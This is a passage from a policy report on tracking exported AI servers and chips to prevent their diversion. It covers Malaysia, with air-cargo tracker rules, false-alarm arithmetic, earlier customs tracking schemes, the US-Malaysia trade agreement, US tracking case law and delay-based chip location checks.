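AI servers often travel by air, where safety rules cover both a tracker's battery and its transmitter. Lithium batteries can catch fire, so airlines treat them as dangerous goods. IATA, the airlines' trade association, used to require a warning mark on packages with most kinds of tracker if a consignment had more than two such packages, according to its *2021 Guidance Document* (2021). The rules have since loosened. *Revisions Incorporated in the 2025-2026 Edition*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, lists a new exception for cargo trackers. IATA's *Dangerous Goods Regulations 67th Edition (English) Addendum* (2026) exempts a tracker in use during transport if its lithium-ion battery holds no more than 20 watt-hours and it meets other conditions. Most of the lithium-ion devices on Brennan's list were already below that limit. With the invented figures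 above, 20 watt-hours would power 2,400 reports.

The transmitter is a separate problem because it could interfere with the aircraft's navigation or communications, and the crew cannot reach it to turn it off. Under IATA's guidance, a tracker must either keep its radio emissions below a set limit or have at least two independent ways to detect flight and shut down its mobile connection, such as sensing a rapid change in altitude and sensing the acceleration of take-off. At cruising height there is normally no mobile network anyway. Low-power links such as Bluetooth may stay on, but they help only if there is a receiver on board. Most trackers therefore leave a gap in the record during a flight.

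Airlines must also approve each type of device. Under an IATA procedure attached to Brennan's paper, the shipper lists every tracker's serial number at booking and specifies which box or pallet it is in. The forwarder repeats these details on the air waybill. If the cargo changes airlines, every airline must confirm that it accepts the device. An airline may hold, delay or return cargo that contains an undeclared tracker.

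If every shipment carried a tracker, the seller, the forwarder and the airline would know about it. The tracker could still deter diversion and expose a shipment that stops reporting, but it would not work like the hidden devices of August 2025, which depend on secrecy.

### Seals and geofences

Even a perfect tracker locates only the package it travels with, not the servers, so someone has to record the servers' serial numbers at packing and check them on arrival.

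Electronic seals narrow this gap. An ordinary seal is a bolt or wire that holds a container door shut and must be broken to open the door. An electronic seal adds a sensor and can send an alarm with its position when someone opens the door or tampers with the seal. Customs services in many places use such devices, and the World Customs Organization's *Smart Security Devices Report* (2025) includes case studies from Hong Kong, Thailand, mainland China and Slovakia. Seals would suit the truck journey from the airport to the data centre better than the flight, because air cargo often travels on open pallets with no door to seal.

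A seal still cannot show what happened before the container was closed. GAO warned that an intrusion alarm can make a container look secure when nobody has checked that the right goods went in. To identify the chips after delivery, officials would need serial-number checks or chips that report their own location, which the White House and members of both houses of Congress had proposed by August 2025.

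The tracking software compares each position with a geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map. For a truck, this is usually a corridor along the planned road. According to Business Daily's *Joint Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda real-time transit cargo tracking starts in January*, the East African system raises an alarm if cargo leaves its route or stops for unusually long, or if someone tries to open the container. If the corridor is one kilometre wide and a position from phone masts is wrong by three, a truck on its planned route will set off the alarm. A ten-kilometre corridor would avoid this, but might also include warehouses and side roads where the cargo should not go.

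### A pallet from Taiwan to Johor

The following example and its times are invented. A pallet of AI servers leaves Taiwan at night, and its tracker transmits nothing during the flight of nearly five hours. The plane lands in Kuala Lumpur at 06:00, and the tracker transmits from the cargo terminal at 06:30. A truck should pick up the pallet at noon and reach the data centre in Johor, more than 300 kilometres south, at about 17:00. Instead, someone has booked the pallet on a flight that leaves for Hong Kong at 14:00 and lands at 18:00.

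The pallet is supposed to be in the terminal all morning, so at first everything looks normal. The monitoring software allows for the truck being an hour late and raises an alarm if the tracker reports from the terminal at 13:00 or later.

| Time between reports | Last report before take-off | Alarm | Time left before take-off | First report from Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13:45 | 13:00 | 1 hour | 18:15 |
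| 1 hour | 13:30 | 13:30 | 30 minutes | 18:30 |
| 6 hours | 12:30 | none | none | 18:30 |

If the tracker reports every six hours, the whole four-hour flight fits between two reports, and the first sign of trouble is a report from Hong Kong. Hourly reports give much earlier warning, but reporting every 15 minutes instead adds only another half-hour. In that time, an analyst has to rule out a late truck and customs officers have to find the pallet. They might have known about the flight a day earlier if they had had the airline's booking.

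Missed reports can also serve as an alarm. The hourly tracker misses its reports at 14:30, 15:30, 16:30 and 17:30 because it is in the air. If officials react to the second missed report, they have two and a half hours before the plane lands to identify the flight and ask the airline to bring the pallet back unopened. They are unlikely to recover it once a forwarder in Hong Kong, which is Chinese territory, has collected it. However, a tracker also stops reporting when its battery fails or it sits in part of a warehouse with no signal.

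The journey by road is easier to monitor. A truck averaging 65 kilometres an hour travels 65 kilometres between hourly reports, and if it takes a wrong turn, it is still in Malaysia. When the tracker reports from the data centre at 17:00, officials know the package has arrived, but someone there has to check whether the servers are still inside.

### False alarms

A delayed truck or a weak signal causes little trouble when investigators follow three shipments, but it becomes a serious problem when they follow every shipment, because legitimate shipments vastly outnumber diverted ones.

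Suppose that companies send 10,000 shipments in a year and that smugglers divert 100 of them. The system detects 80% of the diversions and wrongly raises an alarm on 2% of the honest shipments. These figures are invented too. The number of alerts is then:

true alerts = 100 × 0.80 = 80

false alerts = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

Officials receive 278 alerts, of which 29% are real, and miss 20 diversions. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The last row uses the Department of Homeland Security's targets for its container alarms, which were 95% detection and a combined rate of 0.2% for false alarms and critical failures.

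| Diverted shipments in 10,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 2% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 80% | 2% | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.2% | 95 | 20 | 83% |

This is also why tracking only suspicious shipments is appealing. If investigators track 100 suspicious shipments and smugglers divert half of them, the same tracker produces 40 true alerts and one false one.

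Nobody knows what share of shipments is diverted. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 would fill about 58,000 servers with eight chips each. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in one case in June 2026 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*) and 30 in another reported that October (*Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, Tom's Hardware). If smugglers generally moved servers in lots of 30 to 72, they would have needed roughly 800 to 1,900 shipments over the two years. This does not give a diversion rate, because there is no matching count of lawful shipments.

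Frequent reports make false alarms more likely. A five-day journey with hourly reports involves 120 comparisons with the geofence. If each one had a one in 1,000 chance of triggering an alarm by mistake, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per shipment would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^120 ≈ 11%

To keep the false alarm rate at 2% per shipment, the system could make only one mistake in about 6,000 reports. Engineers can avoid many of these errors by waiting for a second suspicious report before they raise the alarm, but with hourly reports this delays the alarm by an hour, and in the Kuala Lumpur example the pallet would have been in the air by then.

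The tracking system in the example would flag 2.8% of shipments, more than five times the share selected by a US customs system that screens the paperwork of air cargo before it flies to the United States. FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs* reports that GAO estimated the customs system selects less than 0.5% of shipments for manual review. But 278 alerts a year is only about five a week, which a small office could deal with if a phone call settled most of them. It would be harder to have officers ready at every relevant airport, day and night, who could reach a pallet within the hour and had the legal power to hold it.

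### What the devices cost

Trackers are cheap compared with AI servers. The servers reported seized in October 2026 were worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is about $407,000 each. The servers seized in June were worth RM52.9 million, or RM735,000 (roughly $180,000) each.

Kenya's customs service uses reusable tracking devices that cost around $2,500 each (Wanzala 2026, *Real-time electronic tracking system cuts cargo theft, dumping*). That is 0.6% of the price of one of the October servers and 0.02% of the value of the whole shipment. The Department of Homeland Security wanted its container tags to cost less than $175 per trip. Even if 10,000 shipments each needed their own Kenyan-style device and none were returned, the devices would cost $25 million, about the price of 61 of the October servers.

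Delays could cost companies more than the trackers do. If a false alarm held up a $12.2 million shipment for one day, and the buyer had paid for it with a loan at 10% interest, the interest for that day would be about $3,300. Most of the public cost would be for analysts and response teams, who would have to be on duty whether or not anything happened.

### How customs tracking schemes have performed

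Customs services have tried to track cargo on a large scale for two decades. The United States began trying after the September 2001 attacks because it feared that terrorists might hide a weapon in a shipping container. According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security spent more than $60 million between 2004 and 2009 on four projects for container alarms and tracking. By September 2010, none had produced the performance standards it was meant to produce.

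The tracking tags did fairly well. In two tests, the manufacturer sent 200 tagged containers from Yokohama to Los Angeles, and 199 of the tags arrived. But 13–15% of the tags had damage such as loose connectors, and in one test they used more battery power than the requirements allowed. The department also wanted a tag to pass on an alarm within five minutes and to work at least 95% of the time.

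The alarms did worse. One device detected 96% of door openings but only 10% of the holes that testers made in the container's walls, and almost none of them when cargo was close to it. Another detected 96–98% of door openings, but its false-alarm rate ranged from zero to 100% when testers shifted the cargo.

A different device, made by General Electric, came closer to working. FreightWaves' *Smart box tests show low false alarm rates; other problems crop up* reports that it gave false alarms on three of 1,000 containers, or 0.3%, down from 5% a year earlier and as much as 40% before General Electric took it over in 2004. Customs officials still turned away from it, mainly because of false alarms, according to FreightWaves' *DHS presses forward on container security device*. GAO says that operational tests found a relatively high false-alarm rate, which would have created an unmanageable workload.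 Officials could tolerate very few false alarms because the volume of trade was so high. American ports received 9.8 million containers in fiscal year 2009, so even a 0.3% rate would have produced about 29,000 false alarms a year, or 80 a day. AI servers travel in far fewer shipments, so tracking them is more realistic.

Importers did not want to pay for the technology. Some companies in the customs service's trusted-trader programme told GAO that they would rather give up their top status, and the lighter inspections that came with it, than buy the devices. AI servers are much more valuable than most cargo, so their makers would have less reason to object to the cost.

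East African customs services use real-time tracking every day to stop a form of diversion in which traders bring in goods duty-free for a neighbouring country and then sell them on the way. Customs officers used to escort trucks in convoys. Uganda began electronic tracking in 2013 and launched a joint system with Kenya and Rwanda in 2017 (Balamaga 2019, *Countries in East Africa cut transit time*). A seal on the container reports over the mobile network, an alert goes to monitoring centres in each country, and a response team drives to the scene. The system handled just over 32,000 trips in the second half of 2018.

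In December 2018, even this system tracked only about 21% of transit cargo, which the three customs services had identified as very high-risk and sensitive. Kenya also lets some trusted companies move cargo without a tracking device, according to Wanzala.

The reported results are good, but they come mostly from the people who run the system. Joseph Muchoki, who manages it for the Kenya Revenue Authority, says that 99.9% of cargo has moved safely since it began. At that rate, about 32 of the 32,000 trips in late 2018 would not have been completed safely. Muchoki gives no comparable figure for untracked trucks. Balamaga, who managed the project in Uganda, writes that customs detected several thefts and in many cases responded quickly enough to prevent them, but gives no numbers.

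Claims about how much time tracking saves vary widely. *High praise for UK funded tracking system in East Africa* (Lewis, 2024) reports that tracking cut the journey from Mombasa to Kampala from 21 days to four or five. Wanzala reports a fall in transit time from 11 days to four. The Standard's *Tracking tool cuts cargo transit time* reports a saving of only seven hours on the 922 kilometres from Mombasa to the Ugandan border, a journey that took 66 hours that November. In Balamaga's figures, tracked cargo crossed Uganda in 1.6 days in 2018 and untracked cargo in 3.1 days. But the time for untracked cargo had fallen by 1.4 days since 2014, and for tracked cargo by only 0.3, so other changes must have helped as well.

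Private vendors ran Kenya's earlier tracking systems, which failed to send alerts when someone tampered with a seal or diverted cargo, and the state lost substantial revenue, according to *The Effect of Regional Electronic Cargo Tracking Systems on Cargo Safety* (Wakuka, 2024). Wakuka, who works for the Kenya Revenue Authority, surveyed 104 of its staff and found that tracking, monitoring and rapid response were all associated with better cargo security. The survey measures the opinions of people who operate the system, so it is weak evidence of how many diversions the system prevents. The authority is now moving towards seals that users own and buy from several vendors, according to its *Multi-Vendor, User-Owned Electronic Cargo Tracking Seals*.

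Tracking shipments across borders remains awkward even among cooperating countries. Balamaga wrote in 2019 that a shared seal had removed the need to switch devices at the border, but Muchoki said in 2026 that Kenya takes its device off there and sends it back to Mombasa, and that the next country takes over the tracking. Kenya has more than 10,000 devices, but trucks queue at customs in Mombasa when unrest in Uganda delays the devices' return.

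Trucks in East Africa are also tracked under much more favourable conditions than AI servers would be. They follow a known road, and Kenya has response units at ten places along its part of it. A diverted truck takes hours to get far from a unit, but a pallet diverted at an airport can leave the country on the next flight, and the country where it lands may have no interest in sending it back.

Malaysia's customs department adopted such a scheme in 2012, using a system from a local company, Smartag, that sealed containers with radio tags. Equipment at checkpoints usually reads tags of this kind, so they record where a container has passed but not its movements in between. The Star's *Customs goes with Smartag’s RFID solution* (2012) reports that Smartag expected to handle half of all customs transactions in the first year and 80% of container transactions by the next. Two years later, the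 company was still working on a procedure to promote wider use at checkpoints, according to The Star's *SOP proposed for tracking system* (2014).

In May 2023, Malaysian customs was testing an electronic seal that could monitor containers from the port to their registered destination. It was meant to replace the lead seals that officers had used for decades, according to Bernama's *Customs Dept Plans To Use E-Seal Device To Curb Smuggling*. A Malaysian company had developed the technology, which Kenya, Uganda and Rwanda were already using, according to The Malaysian Insight's *Customs Dept tests new container e-seal to combat smuggling* (2023).

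## October 2025: the US-Malaysia trade agreement and the legal basis for tracking abroad

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Donald Trump signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 that put Malaysia's promises to Washington in writing. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) covers tariffs, cheese names, nuclear fuel and many other subjects. Only one article deals with export controls, and it does not mention AI chips.

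### What Malaysia undertook

Article 5.2 obliges Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" them. Unilateral controls, such as the AI chip rules, are those the United States adopts alone rather than through the international groups that agree on common control lists. Backfilling means supplying a customer that American companies may no longer serve.

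Read literally, the article goes well beyond Malaysia's permit rule, because Malaysia would have to act against sales that break US law even when nobody suspects a link to weapons. But it requires Malaysia to align "through its domestic regulatory process", so US rules do not become Malaysian law until Malaysia adopts them. It is also unclear whether "in force" means the US controls of October 2025 or those in effect at any later date. If it means the latter, Malaysia agreed in advance to support future US rules, including the licence requirement that BIS imposed on Malaysia itself in November 2026.

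Malaysia's duty is weaker for companies on American blacklists. It must cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with them, in line with its own laws. In return, the United States "may" take this cooperation into account when it applies its export controls, but it did not promise to approve any licences.

The agreement's main text does not mention trackers, location reports, visits to data centres or the exchange of shipment records, though a few clauses deal with related matters. Article 2.11 commits Malaysia to paperless customs procedures and to processing goods before they arrive, which would give its own officers earlier information. Article 5.3 requires action against transshipment, but only where traders use it to avoid American tariffs, so it concerns goods bound for the United States. The only clause that obliges Malaysia to hand over information on request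 is about state subsidies, and it excludes confidential information about individual companies, which would make up most of a list of who owns which servers.

The agreement leaves Malaysia to choose how it will "ensure" its companies' compliance. An American negotiator could argue, perhaps rightly, that Malaysia cannot do this without some way of knowing where servers go. The American fact sheet, USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, is no more specific and lists "cooperating on export controls" among the commitments.

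### Whether the agreement is in force

The agreement appears not to be in force. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments exchange written notices that their legal procedures are complete, unless they choose another date. MITI, Malaysia's trade ministry, confirmed this in February 2026, according to The Star's *ART only comes into force after Malaysia, US exchange notices, says MITI* (2026). Soon afterwards, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law used for most of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia's new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then said that the agreement no longer existed. The ministry retracted the statement, and Johari's press secretary confirmed it again a few days later.

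By summer 2026 the government had not ratified the agreement but still treated ratification as possible. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described the agreement as unratified on 23 June. The next day, The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026) reported that the government had asked a court to throw out a suit by five opposition MPs over the agreement. In mid-July Johari promised to consult MPs before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). He still spoke of ratification as a future step on 25 July, according to Malaysiakini's Tamil-language report *கட்டாயத் தொழிலாளர் நடைமுறை* (2026).

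The agreement still affects both governments' behaviour. On 25 November 2026 the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods. Johari answered that the total should not exceed the 19% in the agreement. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) adds that Washington might go up to 25% if it finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Those commitments include the one on export controls, so Malaysia could face higher tariffs for neglecting it even before ratifying the agreement.

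### Authority over goods and power on foreign soil

The US claims control over the chips under the EAR, independently of the agreement. These regulations apply to American-made items anywhere in the world, and the foreign direct product rule extends them to some foreign-made items, including Nvidia's chips from Taiwan.

The rule covers a foreign-made chip or server that meets the technical thresholds for advanced chips and is either the direct product of certain American technology or software, or made in a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Chip factories depend so heavily on American tools that the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip.

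Morrison Foerster's legal analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. BIS can therefore require a licence when one Malaysian company sells a server to another, even if the server has never been in the United States. Some of the new controls also bind later holders of the chips, whether or not they took part in the original sale.

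Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's summary, "the law follows the goods". BIS can fine a foreign reseller on its own authority, but to put the reseller in prison, the Justice Department must indict them and persuade another country to arrest and extradite them.

Other governments have disputed such claims. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, partly on the grounds that the equipment relied on American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality. Washington lifted the restrictions that November.

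Even a government that accepts the American rules does not have to let American officers enforce them on its territory. International law lets states make some rules about conduct abroad, but a state may not use police powers in another country without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in the *Lotus* case in 1927. An American agent in Kuala Lumpur therefore cannot open a crate, seize a server or search a data centre unless Malaysia agrees, even when the breach of US law is clear.

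### Inspections, alarms and requests to hold cargo

BIS stations export control officers in several foreign cities to carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and is being used as declared. The officers need the host government to allow the visit and the company to let them in. If either refuses, BIS can only respond by restricting trade with the company. Under an October 2022 policy, if the host government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS puts the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade with it harder. After another 60 days, BIS moves the company to the Entity List, which usually cuts it off from controlled American goods, but four months is more than enough time to empty a data centre.

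An alarm from a shipment tracker leaves much less time to act. In the invented example of the pallet from Taiwan, the hourly tracker raises an alarm in Kuala Lumpur at 13:30, half an hour before the flight to Hong Kong. Suppose the alarm reaches a BIS analyst in Washington, where it is past midnight. The analyst can ask Malaysian customs to hold the pallet, but Malaysian officers need a ground in Malaysian law, such as a missing permit or a false declaration, and a breach of the EAR is not enough by itself.

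American prosecutors can also make a formal request under the US-Malaysia mutual legal assistance treaty. Such requests often take months, so they are useful for collecting evidence after a diversion but too slow to stop a flight. Malaysia can also generally refuse if the conduct is not a crime there.

The airline may be easier to influence. The EAR forbid anyone to transport a controlled item knowing that a violation is about to occur. If BIS tells an airline what it suspects about the pallet, the airline can no longer claim that it didn't know. BIS or US customs can also order whoever holds a suspect export from the United States to return it or unload it on the way, but a pallet that started in Taiwan is not a US export. An airline that ignored BIS's warning would be taking a risk. In 2022, BIS barred several Russian airlines from American aircraft parts and services for flying in breach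 of its rules.

### American court cases on hidden trackers

The trackers that Reuters reported in August 2025 also raise a question under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and their property against unreasonable searches and seizures and often requires officers to get a judge's warrant. Most of the Supreme Court's rulings on how the amendment applies to trackers came in drug cases.

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), Minnesota police hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform with the seller's consent. They followed the drum by car and helicopter to a cabin in Wisconsin, where they found a drug laboratory. The Supreme Court held that tracking the drum was not a search, because anybody could have watched the car on public roads. It left open whether police could use such devices for round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen.

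A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, federal agents put a beeper in a can of ether, again with the consent of the seller, who was an informant. The Court saw no violation in the installation or the delivery, because the can did not yet belong to the buyers when agents installed the beeper. But the Court held that monitoring the beeper inside a private house, where officers could not have seen the can, was a search and normally required a warrant. The government objected that agents who follow an object cannot name in advance the place they will search. The Court answered that a warrant could describe the object, the reasons for tracking it and the length of the surveillance.

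In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a satellite tracker to a Jeep that a suspected drug dealer was already driving. They did so a day after the deadline in their warrant and followed the Jeep for four weeks. All nine justices called this a search, five because police had physically intruded on the suspect's property and four because of the length of the tracking. The Court did not decide whether officers always need a warrant for such a search.

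Whether agents need a warrant to track AI servers therefore depends largely on who owns the servers when the tracker goes in. If a server builder lets agents hide a tracker in a box before handing it to the buyer, the case resembles *Karo*. If agents open a crate that already belongs to the buyer, it looks more like *Jones*, and a warrant is the safer course, although customs officers have wide powers to search goods at the border without one. A federal tracking warrant lasts up to 45 days unless a judge extends it. That is long enough for a flight and a stay in a warehouse, but not for the years a server spends in a data centre.

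It is also unclear how these cases apply inside a data centre. Courts usually protect business premises less than homes, but in *Karo* the Court indicated that using a beeper precise enough to identify one rented storage locker would also have been a search. Using a tracker to locate servers in a particular customer's locked cage might be a search too. If the government put trackers in every shipment, it would also raise the question that *Knotts* left open. Companies would have a weaker argument than individuals, though, because a pallet's movements reveal little about anyone's private life.

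None of these cases involved goods sent overseas. The closest guidance comes from *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), in which American agents and Mexican police searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without an American warrant. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property abroad when the owner had no substantial ties to the United States. A Malaysian reseller therefore probably could not keep location reports from Malaysia out of an American trial. An American company with servers in Johor would have a better chance, but lower courts have held that searches of Americans' property abroad need only be reasonable.

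The agents in *Verdugo-Urquidez* had the approval of the Mexican authorities. American judges decide what evidence to admit, but they cannot authorise anyone to operate in Malaysia. International law has no settled rule for a tracker that agents hide in the United States and that later reports automatically from Malaysia. No American officer acts on Malaysian soil in that case, but Malaysia could still object to the surveillance.

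### A tracker required by licence or agreed by contract

An open requirement avoids much of this uncertainty. BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest it could use them to make exporters verify where chips are. For example, it might approve a sale to Johor on condition that the exporter packs a tracker with the servers, and that the data centre confirms their serial numbers on arrival and lets inspectors in later. The exporter must then tell the buyer which conditions the buyer has to meet. If either breaks a condition, BIS can impose a fine, revoke the licence or refuse the next one.

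BIS can do this only where a buyer needs a licence, which most Malaysian buyers did not until November 2026.

A contract can fill this gap. Nvidia or a server builder could sell only to buyers who promise to leave the tracker in place until delivery, report any move and allow audits. It could also require each reseller to impose the same terms on the next buyer. But the penalties are weaker. The seller can sue, withdraw warranty service or refuse further business, but it cannot have anyone arrested, and a shell company may have no money left by the time the case reaches court. Sellers also have little commercial reason to take action against good customers.

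The buyer's consent settles most of the privacy question in both cases. But if BIS tells companies which terms to use, a court might treat the companies as government agents, as the Supreme Court did in 1989 with railways that tested their staff for drugs under federal rules. Neither a licence condition nor a contract keeps a tracker attached to the servers once someone has unpacked them. Supporters of the Chip Security Act want the chips to report their own location instead.

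### What a Malaysian mandate would need

Malaysia could impose its own tracking requirement, and its officers could then act on the alarms, but it would first need a legal basis. MITI could perhaps make a tracker a condition of a strategic trade permit, but those permits do not cover imports or servers that stay in the country. The Customs Act 1967 allows the government to set conditions on imports, which might support a rule that AI servers may enter only with a tracker or an electronic seal. Officials would probably need a new law to require location reports from servers already installed in data centres.

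The trade agreement could make it harder for Malaysia to require tracking. Article 2.1 forbids Malaysia to use import licensing that restricts American goods or makes them less competitive. Article 3.4 forbids it to make American companies use a particular technology as a condition of doing business there, so a rule that prescribed one brand of seal could be a breach. The US government would be unlikely to complain about a measure it had requested, but an American server maker might ask it to complain.

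A mandate would also have to protect the data. Cloud companies treat customers' names, prices and rack positions as trade secrets, and thieves could use a list of server locations. Importers give such details to customs so that officers can clear the goods and collect duty. If officials want to use this information for export control, the law should specify who may see it and for what purpose, and punish leaks. The Official Secrets Act 1972 makes it a crime to disclose classified records, but a company's shipping data is not automatically classified.

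Data protection law is a limited obstacle to tracking. Malaysia's Personal Data Protection Act 2010 protects information about people rather than companies, and it exempts the federal and state governments. It could apply to a haulage company whose tracker also records a driver's movements, or to a data centre that sends its employees' names abroad. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) confirms that data transfers under the agreement remain subject to the act. The agreement's data-flow clause covers transfers "for the conduct of business", so it does not entitle the US government to Malaysian customs records.

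The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which binds both the United States and Malaysia, offers a model for sharing these records. One customs service can ask another for the details of a specific import or export declaration if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the declaration and has already checked its own records. The requesting service must keep the answer confidential and use it only for the purpose stated in its request. This procedure is suited to checking a suspicious invoice, but it was not designed to report every server's location in real time.

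A live feed would require the two governments to agree on what data Malaysia sends, how fast, which American agencies may see it, how long they may keep it and whether prosecutors may use it in court. The least intrusive arrangement would keep the location data in Malaysia and send Washington only the alarms that Malaysian officers could not explain. American officials would then have to trust Malaysia to investigate honestly, and waiting for Malaysian officers to check each alarm would leave less time to act before the next flight.

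Malaysia would also need information from Washington, because its officers cannot watch for shipments they do not know about. American export filings would help, at least for servers that leave from the United States. But Avellar and Grunewald note that the US government keeps these filings from the public for commercial and national security reasons. They propose a secure platform through which BIS could share filings with accredited auditors. A foreign customs service would need a similar platform.

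### The sovereignty objection

Critics in Malaysia objected to the agreement within days. A Malaysian blog post (Hector, 2025) includes the claim that it "effectively ends" the country's policy of non-alignment by obliging it to copy American sanctions. This overstates Article 5.1, which concerns American restrictions on imports from third countries and lets Malaysia negotiate a timetable for its response. The objection is stronger against Article 5.2, in which Malaysia agreed to align with controls that the United States sets alone.

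MITI replied that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation and that Malaysian law governs how Malaysia carries it out. The ministry also said that Malaysia did not have to amend any law to sign the agreement. This reply understates the commitment, because Malaysia would almost certainly have to widen its permit rule to align it with American controls. In a later statement, MITI (2025) counted at least ten briefings and other sessions with policymakers since May 2025 and argued that refusing to engage would probably have meant much higher tariffs. The tariff argument is realistic, but it partly supports the critics, since it implies that Malaysia had little choice.

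A tracking mandate would strengthen the objection, because Malaysia would be telling a foreign government where Malaysian companies keep equipment they have paid for, to help enforce a law that Malaysia had no part in writing.

The usual reply is that nobody has a right to American chips, so the United States may set conditions for selling them, as it already does with other sensitive goods. Governments that buy American weapons agree to checks on how they use and store them, and countries that import American nuclear reactors or fuel promise not to pass them on without American consent. On this view, Malaysia would accept tracking as a condition of buying American chips and could refuse it by buying others.

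This argument is good when applied to future sales to buyers who know the terms. It is weaker for servers that Malaysian companies bought without such conditions, and for chips that the United States controls only because a Taiwanese factory uses American tools. Malaysia also has few alternatives of similar quality, which limits its freedom to buy elsewhere.

The comparison with weapons and nuclear fuel is also weak because foreign governments themselves agreed to the terms for those exports. A data centre in Johor can promise to admit American inspectors, but only the Malaysian government can give them official powers in Malaysia, and it did not do so in the main text of the trade agreement.

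## December 2025 to 2026: chips that report their own location and the Chip Security Act

A shipment tracker cannot locate servers once they have been unpacked, and American inspectors cannot enter a Malaysian data centre without permission. But an installed AI chip is usually connected to a network, and the time it takes to reply to a message puts an upper limit on its distance from the sender. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it was developing software based on this principle. By then, Congress had been considering the Chip Security Act for seven months. The bill would require location verification for exported AI chips.

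### How an answer limits a chip's distance

Delay-based location verification needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The method uses attestation to identify the chip that answers and a clock to measure how quickly it does so.

Attestation uses a pair of very large numbers, a private key and a public key. The manufacturer stores the private key in a part of the chip that should never reveal it, and records the public key. The chip can use its private key to sign any message. Anyone with the public key can check that this particular chip made the signature, but cannot use the public key to make one.

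A check has five steps:

1. The landmark server generates a long random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key.
3. The chip sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives and checks it against the public key.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance and compares this with the place where the chip should be.

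The random number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance or reuse an old one. The conversion in the last step is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of about 100 kilometres.

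The result is an upper limit, and the chip is usually much closer. In an invented example, a chip is 60 kilometres from the landmark, but the cable between them is 90 kilometres long. The signal spends 0.9 milliseconds in the cable on the round trip, network equipment delays it by 0.3 milliseconds, and the chip takes 0.8 milliseconds to sign. The answer arrives after two milliseconds, which gives a limit of 200 kilometres.

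If the operator knows that this type of chip needs at least 0.7 milliseconds to sign, it can subtract that time and reduce the limit to 130 kilometres. It cannot safely subtract more, because the limit would be too small if the chip signed faster than assumed. The operator can also repeat the check several times and keep the quickest answer, since congestion only adds time.

A quick answer is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow answer does not reliably show that it is far away. An answer that reaches Singapore after 40 milliseconds could have come from Shanghai or from a data centre in Johor with a bad connection.

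### What a two-millisecond answer shows

If a chip in Johor responds to a landmark in Singapore within two milliseconds, it must be within about 200 kilometres of the landmark. The table compares this response time with the fastest possible times from other places, using approximate straight-line distances and ignoring the time the chip needs to sign its response.

| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Fastest answer through fibre |
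|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms |
| Batam, Indonesia | 30 km | 0.3 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 315 km | 3.2 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,430 km | 14 ms |
| Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan | 1,980 km | 20 ms |
| Hong Kong | 2,590 km | 26 ms |
| Shanghai, China | 3,800 km | 38 ms |

An answer from Hainan would take at least ten times as long, so the chip is not in China. This holds even if the signal travels by radio, which moves through air at nearly the full speed of light. That would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time and raise the limit to 300 kilometres.

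But the same answer cannot show which side of a border the chip is on. The 200-kilometre circle contains all of Singapore, most of Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. A faster connection would not solve the problem, because even a 25-kilometre circle around central Singapore reaches Johor Bahru. Moving a server from Johor to Batam would be a reexport, but the server could still pass the check.

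A second landmark could help in some places. For example, a data centre in Johor might be 260 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, while the nearest part of Singapore is almost 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. If a chip responds to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in less than about 2.9 milliseconds, it cannot be in Singapore. However, the signal's round trip to the Johor data centre alone takes 2.6 milliseconds, which leaves 0.3 milliseconds for signing, network equipment and bends in the cable.

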